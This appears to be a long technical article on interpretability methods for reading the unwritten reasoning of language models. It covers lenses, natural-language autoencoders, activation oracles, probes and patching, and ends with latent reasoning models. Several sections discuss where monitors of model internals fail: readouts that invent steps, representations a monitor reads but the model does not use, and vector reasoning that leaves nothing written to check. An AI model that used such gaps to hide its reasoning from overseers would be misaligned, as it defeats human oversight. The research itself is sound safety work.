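The numbers' small size can't be the whole reason, because the lens did show "nine" and then "seven" for 3² − 2. It may matter more whether the model has computed the number or can copy it from the prompt. This is a guess, because none of these experiments compares the two directly. In the graph for Sonnet 4.5, the 2 never appeared as a number, although "doubled" did. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may have partly merged "+ 7" into one operation too. English has no single word for adding seven, so the lens would have nothing to show for that operation.

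### Turning an activation into sentences

The lens lists 21, 42 and "doubled" separately, whereas a verbalizer could in principle write that the model doubled 21 to get 42. Training a verbalizer is difficult because nobody has correct descriptions of activations to use as examples. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this problem by testing whether a description contains enough information to rebuild the activation. Their natural-language autoencoder has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study.

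1. Run the model on some text and save one activation $h$, from a layer about two-thirds of the way up.
2. Give the verbalizer a fixed instruction with a placeholder token in it, and put $h$ where the placeholder's vector would go. The verbalizer writes a few short paragraphs.
3. Give only those paragraphs to the reconstructor, a copy of the model that stops at the layer $h$ came from. It produces a vector $\hat{h}$.
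4. Measure the squared distance between $h$ and $\hat{h}$, and train both parts to make it smaller.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to predict the original activation from the description. The verbalizer learns through reinforcement learning. For the open models, it writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely.

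Training from plain copies doesn't work, because the verbalizer has never been given an activation in place of a word and writes nonsense. The researchers therefore start by cutting off passages at random points, having Claude Opus 4.5 summarise each passage up to the cut, and saving the model's activation at the cut. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. In later training, a penalty for drifting too far helps keep the descriptions readable.

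They report quality as the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\text{average of } \|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than guessing that average every time, and 1 means it is perfect. The summaries alone give about 0.3 to 0.4, and full training raises this to between 0.6 and 0.8. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, a shorter account for general readers, reports that early descriptions aren't insightful but become more informative as the reconstructions improve.

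This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true. Training could even produce a private code between the two parts, in which odd word choices carry information that a human reader would miss. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of such a code. Paraphrasing a description, shuffling its points or translating it into French lowered the score only slightly, so most of the useful information must be in the description's ordinary meaning.

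False statements are a bigger problem. Given a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the text doesn't mention. Claims about the general theme of a text were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Further training didn't noticeably reduce the rate of false claims. The errors in detail are a problem for arithmetic, where the theme is usually obvious and the reader wants the details.

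Still, the method can pick up a computed number. In one case, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a simple calculation and told it to use a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before it called the tool and then relied on that value. An attribution graph, which doesn't use the verbalizer, supported this by showing that features for "ends with 91" were active on the original question.

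Researchers can also use a description to intervene on the model. They edit the description, run the reconstructor on both versions, and add the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation. In a couplet that Opus 4.6 would have ended with "rabbit", Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the description's references to rabbits into references to mice, and changed the related rhymes and food to match. When the intervention was strong enough, the model stopped rhyming on "rabbit" and mostly ended on "mouse" or "house". They reported that the method worked about half the time, and some of the completions were odd.

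### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is also a language model that receives activations and writes text, but it answers a user's questions, such as which values the model being studied has computed so far. Researchers train it by giving it activations from a text and asking about something they already know, such as an instruction the model was given. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that this limits training to facts the researchers can establish, so the oracle has to generalise from a narrow set of examples. An autoencoder can train on any activation, because it learns to reconstruct the activation itself.

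The question makes an oracle easier to direct, but it also indicates what kind of answer to produce. If someone asks for the steps of a calculation, the oracle will probably list some, whether or not the model took any.

### A test on 900 competition problems

In 2026, researchers tested whether verbalizers could recover a model's reasoning on about 900 easy competition problems, about 600 from American middle-school contests and 300 from Hungarian high-school contests. They used publicly available autoencoders for the open models Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, and an activation oracle for Qwen3 8B.

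Each model had to answer immediately, without written reasoning. To help, the researchers gave it ten example problems and repeated the problem five times. They then took the activation at the last token before the answer and gave it to the verbalizer without the problem or the answer. Most of the relevant computation seems to happen at that token, because little changed when they blocked it from attending to the tokens between it and the problem after the early layers.

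Five instances of Claude Opus 4.7 graded each description on seven points: the model's output, the correct answer, the problem, the method, the intermediate values, whether the reasoning was coherent, and any mistake that explained a wrong output. The grades, from lowest to highest, were "absent", "spurious", "ambiguous", "lax" and "strict". For the output, "ambiguous" meant the right number appeared somewhere, "lax" meant a reader could pick it out with reasonable confidence, and "strict" meant the description gave it clearly with no competing candidates.

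Gemma answered only 15% of the problems correctly and Llama 18%. A model may guess on a problem far beyond its ability, and then there is no reasoning to find, so most of the analysis uses the 123 easiest problems. Each model got 45 of these right and 78 wrong.

| What the description contained | Gemma, right | Gemma, wrong | Llama, right | Llama, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's output, somewhere | 84% | 47% | 78% | 38% |
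| The model's output, singled out | 42% | 0% | 44% | 10% |
| A hint of steps that could lead to the output | 76% | 14% | 60% | 21% |
| Something like a chain of thought | 16% | 1% | 16% | 0% |

Even on problems the models solved, only about one description in six resembled a line of reasoning. Qwen2.5's descriptions were much worse. The researchers trusted such comparisons between autoencoders more than the percentages, because it was hard to get graders to apply vague standards consistently.

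Some of the gaps may arise because the verbalizer receives only one activation, from about two-thirds of the way up the model, where the model may not yet have reached an answer. In Opus 4.5, the value 21 ranked first in the lens only at layer 71, and 42 and 49 did so later. If the steps in Gemma are spread across layers in a similar way, we shouldn't expect one description to contain the whole chain. Hao's *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers* proposes a related tool that would describe what the model computes between two layers instead of its state at one.

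### Two problems in detail

One of the best descriptions comes from Gemma on Problem 533, which asks for the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5). The usual method is to divide the difference in height by the difference in width:

$$\frac{9 - (-5)}{6 - (-1)} = \frac{14}{7} = 2$$

Gemma answered 2. The description contained the general formula for a slope, the value 14/7 and the answer 2, along with stray values such as 1.5. When the prompt used different examples and stated the problem only once, a new description again contained the formula, 14/7 and 2, but its stray values included 2.8 and 1.4.

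The formula is weak evidence, since any textbook page about slopes has it. The fraction 14/7 is more informative because it depends on the two points. A verbalizer that had recovered only "slope" and "2" could just as easily have written 4/2 or 6/3.

Another problem asks how many bottles of water 12 boys and 3 scout leaders need at 3 bottles each. Gemma answered 45. The description got the story wrong and included the false equation "15 × 4 = 15". However, 15 is the number of people, which appears in neither the problem nor the answer. The better cases are typically like this, with a plausible intermediate value in a muddled description.

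Gemma answered problem 549 incorrectly, and the description seems to explain why. The problem asks for the smallest positive $n$ such that $2^n + 1$ and $2^n - 1$ are both composite, meaning that each is a product of smaller whole numbers. The correct answer is 6, which gives 65 and 63, but Gemma answered 561. The description mentioned "composite numbers with Carmichael properties" and the smallest composite number that is a pseudoprime. Pseudoprimes are composite numbers that pass a standard test for primes. Carmichael numbers pass that test in an especially strong form, and the smallest is 561. Gemma appears to have answered a different, better-known question about composite numbers.

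The description never mentions 561, although it includes the correct answer, 6, among several other numbers. The explanation rests on the word "Carmichael", which fits an otherwise baffling output. Of the descriptions for the 763 problems that Gemma got wrong, only two identified a mistake that explained the output with reasonable confidence.

### Reading the steps or inventing them

The main objection is that the verbalizer might recover only the problem from the activation, predict the answer, and fill in the steps that would normally come between. Such a description could look exactly like a record of the model's reasoning. It could even be correct, since there are few sensible ways to find a slope.

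The reconstruction score doesn't rule this out. The researchers showed Claude Sonnet 4.6 ten example descriptions and had it write imitations from the problem statements, without access to any activation. A single imitation usually led to a worse reconstruction than the real description, but the best of ten scored as well as the real one. Picking the best of ten favors the imitations, so the test doesn't show that the real descriptions are inventions, only that a description can score that well without any information from the activation about how the model solved the problem.

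The activation oracle fared worse. Given the activations from the problem text, it reliably wrote convincing solutions that ended in the right answer, and it did so just as often when the model had got the problem badly wrong. The oracle was evidently solving the problem itself. Given only the later activations, it sometimes wrote a fluent solution to a slightly different problem. For example, when the problem was how many 24-cent cans of soup someone can buy with $1.00, the oracle divided 100 by 25 and got 4, which is also the right answer to the original problem.

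The autoencoders' results on wrong answers support the same conclusion, though less clearly. It is easier to invent a sensible route to a correct answer than to a wrong one, so a verbalizer that invents steps would produce more coherent ones when the model is right. The table shows that pattern. Part of the difference might arise because correct answers are also easier to guess, so the researchers looked across the full set at descriptions from which a reader could single out Gemma's output. Reasonably coherent steps appeared in 27% of those with a correct output, but in only one of the 26 with a wrong output. However, a verbalizer that reads the model's steps rather than inventing them might produce the same pattern, because a model that gets a problem wrong may not have followed any coherent steps.

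On 24% of the easy problems that Gemma got wrong, the correct answer appeared in the description. For example, the description for Problem 549 included the correct answer, 6. Gemma may have represented that answer internally but output a different one, or the verbalizer may have solved the problem independently.

The descriptions represent the problems poorly, which is some evidence against the objection. A verbalizer that turns a question about scouts into one about students seems unlikely to be able to calculate that there were 15 of them. But it can write only a few paragraphs and has no incentive to restate the problem, so it may have recovered more than it wrote down.

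Even a faithful reading may describe something the model didn't use. On a problem about the diagonals of an octagon, Gemma's description contained the formula $n(n-3)/2$ and the correct answer, 20. Gemma might have memorized the answer and recalled the formula alongside it. The formula appeared in the description from layer 38 and the answer in the one from layer 39, and Gemma could evaluate the formula for $n = 8$ when prompted. Both facts are consistent with Gemma having used the formula, but neither is strong evidence that it did.

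Training the verbalizer and reconstructor together may make ungrounded details more likely. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the verbalizer can add such details and the reconstructor can learn to use them. They built a variant, the oracle lens, in which the reconstructor first learns to turn phrases into known directions and then stays fixed. It explained 31% of the variance, considerably less than the autoencoders, though on a slightly different measure. They suspect from its design that it adds fewer ungrounded details, but they did not measure this.

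### Steering as a check

If Gemma answered 561 because it was using the concept of Carmichael numbers, correcting that concept should also correct the answer. The researchers edited the description of Problem 549 so that it referred to powers of two with composite neighbours. They then steered Gemma with the difference between the two reconstructions, as in the rabbit experiment, and its answer changed from 561 to 6.

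The controls make this result much less impressive. Vectors made in the same way from other problems also corrected Problem 549 about 17% of the time. Across 65 problems that seemed suitable for steering, a problem's own vector corrected the answer in 11 cases, and a vector from a randomly chosen other problem did so in 10. The content of the edit therefore made almost no difference overall. Gemma was often close enough to the right answer that a push in an unrelated direction produced it.

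The explanation was also easy to guess. Claude Opus 4.7 identified the Carmichael mistake from the problem and output, without seeing the description. When Gemma itself wrote imitation descriptions from the same information, 3 out of 10 mentioned Carmichael numbers.

On the other wrong answer with a convincing explanation, a similar edit changed the first token of Gemma's answer, but the full answer was still wrong. The researchers also tried steering Llama on the ten most promising problems, which sometimes changed the answer but never to the correct one. They suggest this may be partly because Llama seems to write up to three digits per token and Gemma only one.

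The swaps on "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7" are much better evidence than the competition test because each swap predicted a particular wrong answer, such as 133, which the model was very unlikely to give otherwise. The competition test counted a move to the correct answer, which a model may reach for many reasons. A stricter competition test would edit the description towards a new wrong answer. In the scouts problem, for instance, changing 15 people to 16 should change the answer from 45 to 48.

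### How much the reconstructions miss

The researchers also measured the fraction of variance left unexplained, which is 1 minus the FVE. A value above 1 means the autoencoder does worse than always predicting the average activation. On the competition problems, the value was above 1 for Qwen2.5's autoencoder and below 1 for Gemma's and Llama's.

They then changed only the price of a can in the soup problem, producing minimal pairs. On these prompts, all three autoencoders reconstructed the activations less accurately than the average activation did. This is compatible with Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' report that their own models explain 0.6 to 0.8 of the variance on ordinary text, because the average is a much harder baseline to beat when the prompts are nearly identical. Suppose that activations on ordinary text lie at an average squared distance of 1 from their mean, and that the autoencoder's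 squared error is 0.3. It leaves 30% of the variance unexplained. If the activations for different soup prices lie at an average squared distance of only 0.1 from their own mean, the same error leaves 300% unexplained.

An autoencoder can be good at telling a math problem about soup from a poem but too imprecise to track the soup's price. Its descriptions may still contain some information about the price. Gemma's reconstructions reflected the change in price, Llama's reflected it weakly, and Qwen2.5's showed no sign of it.

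In later comments on the results, a reader asked whether Qwen2.5's autoencoder did badly only because the problems were too hard for the model. The researchers checked the 39 problems that Qwen2.5 had answered correctly out of the 123 easiest. Only 10 of the 39 reconstructions beat the average, so difficulty doesn't explain most of the failure.

The reader also asked whether the reconstructions might all be off in the same direction, like a bathroom scale that adds three kilos to everyone. One can remove such an error by subtracting the average reconstruction and adding the average activation:

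$$\hat{h}_i \;\rightarrow\; \text{unit}\big(\hat{h}_i - \text{mean}(\hat{h}) + \text{mean}(h)\big)$$

Here "unit" rescales the result to length 1. After this correction, more than three-quarters of Qwen2.5's reconstructions beat the average. A large part of its error was therefore a constant offset, and the raw score had understated how well it distinguished one problem from another. But the correction changes only the vectors, not the descriptions, and Qwen2.5's autoencoder was still almost insensitive to the numbers in a problem.

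The reader concluded that the current open autoencoders aren't very useful but hoped that further training might change this, and proposed checking whether descriptions that reconstruct better also get better grades. Evidence from Anthropic's models gives that hope some support. As reconstruction improved, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' descriptions did better on five tests of whether they contained known information. Some gains were small, such as a rise from 83% to 86% on a classification test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also note that a language model given the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so the tests can't show whether a verbalizer has read the steps of a calculation or worked them out from the question.

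## Readable but unused, used but unreadable

A linear probe is much less capable than a verbalizer, so it is less likely to solve the problem itself. Even so, finding a value with a probe doesn't prove that the model computed it, and failing to find one doesn't prove that it is absent. Most of the evidence for these limits comes from one independent researcher, Shalev Merin. He set the pass criteria for most of his experiments before running them, which made it harder to choose favourable ones afterwards. But his tests of computed values cover only a few models and simple tasks.

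### A digit that an ordinary probe can't find

Minimal pairs are prompts that differ in a single token, such as Shalev Merin's sets of ten maths problems with only one digit changed. Comparing each activation with the average of its set let a probe read the digit at the last prompt token with 0.79 to 0.88 accuracy in three models. An ordinary probe reached at most 0.52, even when trained on 45,000 questions.

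A toy example shows how the digit can be present but hard to read. Suppose one number in the activation equals 7.0 plus a tenth of the digit for one question, and 6.7 plus a tenth of the digit for another. A value of 7.2 could then mean a 2 in the first question or a 5 in the second, and an ordinary probe can't distinguish the two. The averages over each question's ten copies are 7.45 and 7.15. Subtracting each question's average from 7.2 leaves −0.25 for the 2 and 0.05 for the 5, and each digit now gives the same result in both questions.

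The probe's wrong guesses were no closer to the true digit than random guesses, so real activations don't represent the digit on a scale like this. But the basic problem is the same. In Ouro-1.4B, a model that runs its layers several times, the ten copies varied only 5–7% as much as different questions did. The size of the trace also matters. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, replacing the digit with a random word left a larger trace in directions that varied just as much, and an ordinary probe identified the word with an accuracy of 0.24 to 0.74, compared with 0.12 to 0.14 for the digit.

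A failed probe is weak evidence that a value is absent, especially when the researcher reads only the position where the answer begins. In Ouro-1.4B, an ordinary probe read the digit perfectly at the digit's own token but did no better than chance from three tokens later. More training data might help, though the last doubling of the training set raised the score by less than 0.01 on the original kind of question.

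Minimal pairs alone can't be used to monitor a model, because the probe needs other copies of the question. It doesn't need all of them, since subtracting just one still gave 0.65 to 0.90 across four models. A monitor could in principle run the model again on an edited prompt and compare, but this requires knowing which token to edit.

### How a probe can do the addition itself

A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe reads. Shalev Merin added an irrelevant sentence to the problem, such as one saying that a nearby park has 43 red benches. Using minimal pairs, he could read the number of benches from the last prompt token of Ouro-1.4B with an accuracy of at least 0.96, and the colour with at least 0.99. Changing the number changed the first token of the model's answer in at most 2.6% of the sets. The model carries information about the benches to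 the end of the prompt but hardly ever uses it in the answer.

If traces of all the inputs are there, a probe for a computed value may be reading the inputs instead. Suppose an activation contains two numbers, $a$ and $b$, separately and nothing else. A probe can give each candidate sum $s$ the score

$$\text{score}(s) = 2s(a+b) - s^2$$

For each candidate sum $s$, the score $2s(a+b) - s^2$ is a linear function of $a$ and $b$, so a linear probe can compute it. With $a = 3$ and $b = 4$, the candidates 6, 7 and 8 score 48, 49 and 48. The correct sum always scores highest, because the score equals $(a+b)^2 - (s-a-b)^2$. The probe would read the sum perfectly even though the network had never added the numbers.

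### Four tests for a computed sum

Shalev Merin's protocol is meant to distinguish a sum the network has computed from copies or a mixture of the two numbers. For example, if Maya has 3 stickers, gets 4 more and then uses 2, the answer is $a + b - c = 5$, and the intermediate value 7 appears nowhere in the text. The questions are whether 7 is in the model's activations and whether the model uses it.

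The first requirement is to show that the activations contain the sum, not just copies of $a$ and $b$, so a probe on the activations has to beat a baseline probe that receives only $a$ and $b$. To keep the baseline probe from doing the addition itself, both probes predict the remainder after dividing the sum by 5, which is 2 for both 3 + 4 and 1 + 1. Because the remainders wrap around, no probe that scores $a$ and $b$ separately and adds the scores can be right for every pair of digits.

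The way the network combines the numbers also has to follow the operation. In a twin problem, Maya gives away 4 stickers instead of getting 4, so the model needs $a - b$. After removing whatever copies can explain, Shalev Merin measures how much of the remaining variation in the activations the sum and the difference each account for. Let $D_+$ be the sum's lead over the difference on plus problems, and $D_-$ the difference's lead over the sum on minus problems. The score is their average:

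$$I = \frac{D_+ + D_-}{2}$$

Suppose the sum accounts for 12% and the difference for 4% on plus problems, while the sum accounts for 6% and the difference for 14% on minus problems. The correct answer leads the other quantity by 8 points on both kinds of problem, so $I = 8$. If the network favoured differences regardless of the problem, with 4% for the sum and 12% for the difference on both kinds, the leads would be −8 on plus problems and 8 on minus problems, and $I$ would be 0.

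A network can also mix $a$ and $b$ in ways that happen to favour the right operation slightly. To see how large this effect could be, Shalev Merin built 420 sets of artificial activations that contained copies and generic mixtures but no computed sum. He then divided $I$ by the average share of the label each problem needs. In the example, the needed labels account for 12% and 14%, so the ratio is 8/13, or about 0.62. The highest ratio in the artificial sets was 0.19. He set the pass mark at 0.30 and required both leads to be positive.

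Finally, the model has to use the sum. Take a partner problem in which Maya gets 5 stickers instead of 4, so that the sum is 8. If $U$ contains the directions that represent the sum, the experimenter replaces that part of the activation $h$ with the same part of the partner's activation $h'$:

$$h \leftarrow h + UU^\top(h' - h)$$

If the model uses the sum, its answer should change from 5 to 6. But the partner's activation also contains a copy of the 5, and the model could use that copy to get 6. Shalev Merin therefore removes the copy's directions from $U$ first. A value counts as used if the replacement beats a random one by at least 10 percentage points, as unused only if the possible gain is below 2 points, and as unclear otherwise.

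### Checking the tests on known cases

The first version of the operation test missed a sum that the model was about to write. Its replacement passed in Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Mistral was a substitute for Qwen2.5-1.5B, which got only 78% of the problems right, short of the required 80%. Shalev Merin chose Mistral after he knew this result, but he had already settled on the statistic.

The test for use found a value that Qwen2.5-7B was about to write and changed it in 61% of pairs. When he changed a written digit that the model needed four tokens later, the later result changed in 81% of pairs. He concedes that both successes were close to guaranteed. A harder check used five small networks trained from scratch on a task that requires an intermediate value they never write. A separate search had located this value eight tokens before the answer. Replacing it there changed the answer 60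 to 98 percentage points more often than a random replacement. The test found nothing in networks trained on a similar task that doesn't need the value.

In the small networks, the operation test was also positive at the filler tokens, where the value was readable but the networks didn't use it. Passing the test therefore suggests that a computed value is present, but not that the network uses it there.

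Removing the copies can cause the opposite mistake, making a used value look unused. When the removal also took away more than half of the value's own directions, the test for use succeeded in only three of the five small networks. In one of the other two, the value tested as unused, although replacing it without removing the copies changed the answer in 97% of pairs.

### A country the model can read but doesn't use

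One experiment on a pretrained model let Shalev Merin compare two positions that hold the same concept. He gave Qwen2.5-7B prompts of the form "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is", with 1,038 cities from 25 countries. The country is the bridge entity, and the model never writes it.

A simple readout compared each activation with the average activation for each country. From layer 12 of 28 onwards, it identified the country from the activation at the last token of the prompt with 0.92 to 1.00 accuracy. At the last token of the city's name, its accuracy was 0.94 to 0.96 from layer 8 onwards. These accuracies alone give no reason to treat the two positions differently.

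Patching can distinguish information the model uses from information that is only readable. Replacing the whole activation at the city's token with one from a city in another country gave the other country's capital in 82–84% of prompts, at layers 4 to 12. The same replacement at the last token had almost no effect until after layer 20. By layer 24 it always changed the answer, but the model had already found the capital by then. The narrower test, which replaced only the directions representing the country at layers 8, 12 and 16, changed the answer in 79% of pairs at the city's token and in none at the last token.

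The model evidently uses the country at the city's token and then passes on what it needs. Before layer 20, the country readable at the end of the prompt is a by-product. The bridge-entity swaps in Claude changed every token position at once, so they couldn't show which positions mattered. However, if the country is replaced at the last token, the model might restore it by reading the city's token again, so a copy that is unnecessary here might matter if the one at the city's token were missing.

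### Sub-answers before a chain of thought

The gap between readable and used also affects claims about when a model works something out. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, conclude that models compute intermediate results while they write a chain of thought (CoT), not when they first read the question. A typical problem is "A=1+B, B=2+3; A=?". The model copies out the equations, writes the sub-answer B=5, and uses it to get A=6.

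They trained a separate linear probe for every token position, layer and variable, using 10,000 problems, and tested it on 2,000 problems with different sums. They dated each value $v$ to the first position where a probe at any layer was right more than 90% of the time:

$$t^*(v) = \min\{t \mid \max_\ell \text{acc}(t, \ell, v) > 0.9\}$$

On this kind of problem, the best probe in Qwen2.5-7B read B with 50.5% accuracy and A with 17.9% before the chain began. During the chain, both figures rose above 97%. All nine models tested crossed the 90% threshold only during the chain.

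They also patched in activations from other problems, one equation and four layers at a time. Patching the chain often changed the final answer, but patching the question had little effect. The model's "B=5" depended on the copy of "B=2+3" just before it in the chain.

This is good evidence that the chain doesn't rely on a sub-answer from the question, but the model may already have computed one. Because the chain repeats the equation, the model can work out B again from that text.

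The probe results are also inconclusive. An accuracy of 50.5% is far from zero, but it might come from a partly computed B or from copies of the 2 and the 3. Shalev Merin repeated the measurement in Qwen2.5-7B and got 64% for B and 32% for A. He then tested the same kind of probe on the digits printed in the question. At the last prompt token, its accuracy for the first digit of B's equation was only 59%, although the minimal-pair method identified that digit perfectly there. Under the 90% rule, the digit would wrongly have counted as absent from that position.

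### What the new tests could settle

Shalev Merin ran the protocol on these problems at the end of B's equation and at the last prompt token. At both positions, the network had combined the two digits in a way that copies of them couldn't explain. But its activations favoured the difference on both plus and minus problems, so the result of the operation test was unclear. The same pattern had appeared in his control, three tokens before the model wrote a sub-answer, so it doesn't show that B is absent.

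To test whether the model uses an early B, he had to stop it from recomputing B from the chain. One way was to use a shorter chain, "b = 5, a = 6", that doesn't repeat the equation, and another was to have the model answer directly. The table shows how often each replacement at the end of B's equation had the effect that changing B would have.

| What he replaced | Short chain: written B changed | No chain: answer changed |
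|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 96% | 87% |
| Copy of B's second digit | 96% | 88% |
| B itself, with copies removed | 2% | 4% |

The model therefore takes mostly the digit from this position, and it can do the addition later. If he had left the copy in when replacing B, the written B would have changed in 30% of pairs in the short chain, and he might have taken that as evidence of an early sub-answer.

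These results depend on having found the right directions for B. Another experiment without a chain avoided this dependence by replacing entire activations at the five tokens between B's equation and the token just before the answer, at every layer. For example, the problem "A=1+B, B=3+2" and its partner "A=2+B, B=3+1" both have the answer 6, but B is 5 in the first and 4 in the second. If the five tokens carry B on its own, inserting the partner's activations should make the model add its own 1 to the partner's 4 and answer 5, which is wrong for both problems. This happened in at most 0.3% of pairs. Replacing the digit's own token instead had the expected effect in 88–90%.

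The model therefore doesn't carry B on its own through those tokens. It might still carry a finished answer, which the experiment would miss because both problems have the same answer. The replacement produced the partner's answer in about 8% of pairs with different answers, below the 10% he had required. Most of the effect came from the equals sign just before the answer, though he found this only in an unplanned follow-up.

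For problems answered directly, these results fit the conclusion of Kudo and colleagues about B. They don't show whether the model ever forms B as a separate step, since it might look up the answer from all three digits at once, and they don't rule out a weak early version of the final answer. With a written chain, the protocol couldn't show whether the model had B beforehand. The re-test also covers only one of the original nine models and one of five kinds of problem. The conclusion may well be right, but the probe accuracies are poor support for it. Before a direct answer, a probe read B with up to 58% accuracy at the last prompt token, even though replacing the whole activation there had almost no effect.

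The protocol's result on Ouro was also incomplete: an unwritten sum narrowly passed the operation test, but whether the model uses it remained unresolved.

### "Spanish" in four tasks

Whether a model uses a concept also depends on the task. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude four kinds of task about short passages whose language was obvious but never named. They swapped the J-lens vector for the passage's language with the vector for another language across the tokens of the question. The table shows an example in which "French" replaced "Spanish" for a Spanish passage.

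| Task | Normal response | Response after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway through | Yes | Yes |

For the last task, the passage contained a French sentence. If the model had used the swapped concept to judge that sentence, it should have detected nothing odd, but it still detected the change. The second task represents a wider group of questions that require the model to apply its knowledge of the language. For example, when the model was asked for the word for "hello", its answer changed from "Hola" to "Bonjour".

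Across eight passages, the name of the language appeared in the lens about equally often in all four tasks. The swap changed the answers in the first two tasks on essentially every trial and left those in the other two largely unaffected. A monitor reading the lens would therefore correctly report "Spanish" every time, but its report wouldn't show whether the model was using that representation to answer.

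The model must have another source of information about the language when it continues the text. Gurnee and colleagues attribute this to automatic processing outside the J-space, like the skills people use without thinking. But the swap covered only the question's tokens, so the model could have continued in Spanish by drawing on the passage itself, including any "Spanish" representation there. The experiment shows only that continuation doesn't depend on the "Spanish" representation at the question's tokens.

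The layer can also matter. In another task, the model needed J-lens vectors in earlier layers to avoid mentioning a concept, but not to name it, which depended on the later layers.

### A line length the lens doesn't show

The opposite case is information that the model uses but the lens doesn't show. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude passages broken into lines of similar length and had it continue them. The model started new lines at about the right column, so it must have kept track of the length. Yet number words and two-digit numbers were almost entirely absent from the top of the lens readout.

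The count appeared in the lens when the researchers asked the model about it. For one passage, the model gave the line length as 46, and numbers appeared at twenty token positions. When the researchers asked only for the first letter of the number, the model answered "F", for "forty-six", and numbers appeared at even more positions, although the model never wrote one.

Swapping every count in the forties for the corresponding one in the sixties changed the first answer from 46 to 65 and the second from "F" to "S", but it didn't move the line break in the continuation task. Results were similar across eleven passages.

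The model broke its lines correctly while the lens showed no count. This is stronger evidence than the unchanged line break, because with no counts in the lens there was hardly anything to swap.

"Unreadable" here means unreadable by the J-lens. The model may represent line length in directions that don't match any number token. A probe trained on line lengths might find them, but someone would first have to suspect that line length mattered. A lens doesn't require anyone to choose what to look for, but it can miss information the model is using.

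In a similar example from grammar, the model correctly supplied an adjective, "unacceptable", as the next word of a passage without "adjective" appearing in the lens. When the model instead had to say which part of speech would come next, adjective-related words appeared there at three positions in the same passage. The same thing happened with the past tense.

This makes it harder to monitor a model by questioning it. A question can make a concept appear in the lens even if it wasn't there during the original task. In the line-length experiment, asking about the count also made the answer depend on the count's representation. An auditor who did this would read the count accurately and change the answer by swapping it, and could wrongly conclude that the same representation had controlled the line breaks.

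## Models that reason in vectors instead of words

The models discussed so far learned to predict text, and any reasoning steps they take without writing them out are a by-product of that training. Developers design latent reasoning models to take such steps, because writing out a chain of thought is slow and one word carries much less information than a vector of several thousand numbers. The drawback is that an overseer has no written reasoning to read.

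### Where the extra steps go

An ordinary model turns its final vector into a word, then turns that word back into a vector as input for the next pass. Two training methods, Coconut and CODI, skip the word. Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, write this as

$$z_k = h^{(L)}_{\ell_k - 1}, \qquad \text{input}_{\ell_k} \leftarrow z_k$$

where $\ell_k$ is the position of the $k$th latent vector and $L$ is the last layer. The final vector at one position becomes the input at the next. After a fixed number of latent vectors, six in the experiments below, the model goes back to words and gives its answer.

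Both methods train models on worked solutions. Coconut starts with a model that writes its steps and gradually replaces the written steps with latent vectors. CODI trains a written and a latent version together, and trains their internal states to match at one key token. It also passes each latent vector through a small extra network before feeding it back.

Looped models run the same layers several times before predicting each token, without adding positions. Ouro-1.4B runs its whole stack of 24 layers four times. Huginn has two opening layers, a core of four and two closing layers, and repeats only the core, so 16 repeats make 2 + 4 × 16 + 2 = 68 layers. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, point out that the two models also differ in how they receive the prompt. Ouro receives it once, and each later loop works only on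 the previous loop's output. Huginn's core starts from random noise and receives the prompt again at every repeat.

Suppose the problem is 2 × 3 + 1, with 6 as the intermediate value.

| Model | Where the 6 could sit | How the next step could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut or CODI | In a latent vector between the question and the answer | Later positions read it through attention |
| Ouro | At the last token of the question, after an early loop | The next loop adds 1 to it |
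| Huginn | At the last token of the question, after an early repeat of the core | The next repeat receives it together with the prompt |

In Coconut, the 6 stays at its own position until the model answers, but a looped model may overwrite it on the next pass, so a monitor has to read it between passes.

### Whether the models use their latent steps

In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) trained Coconut and CODI versions of two small models, GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.2 1B. They cut the reasoning short after zero to five latent vectors and made the model answer. The table shows how much of its reasoning each model needed, on average, before its answer to a grade-school word problem stopped changing.

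| Type of reasoning | GPT-2 Small | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 99.3% | 90.6% |
| Coconut | 69.0% | 22.5% |
| CODI | 53.6% | 37.7% |

On two sets of logic puzzles, the latent models needed at most 4% of their latent steps and usually none. Earlier researchers had credited Coconut's success on these puzzles to a search through many paths at once in the latent vectors. That explanation is hard to believe if the model gives the same answer without those vectors. One set also has a shortcut, since always following the category with the most subcategories leads to the right answer.

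The advantage on the puzzles probably comes from training. The latent models had learned from worked solutions, while the models trained to answer immediately had not. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained single models to answer in all three ways, latent reasoning and immediate answers scored within 0.4 percentage points of each other on the puzzles. On the word problems, latent reasoning ranged from 2.4 points worse than immediate answers to 5.9 points better. These results may understate the value of latent reasoning, because the combined training seems to have harmed it. CODI on Llama scored 56.0% on the word problems when trained separately but 33.7% in the combined model.

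Larger models also seem to depend little on their latent vectors. Chang and colleagues found that in models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, removing every latent vector changed only 10.7% of answers. Keeping the first one reduced this to 8.7%. They call the early vectors critical, though most answers didn't depend on them.

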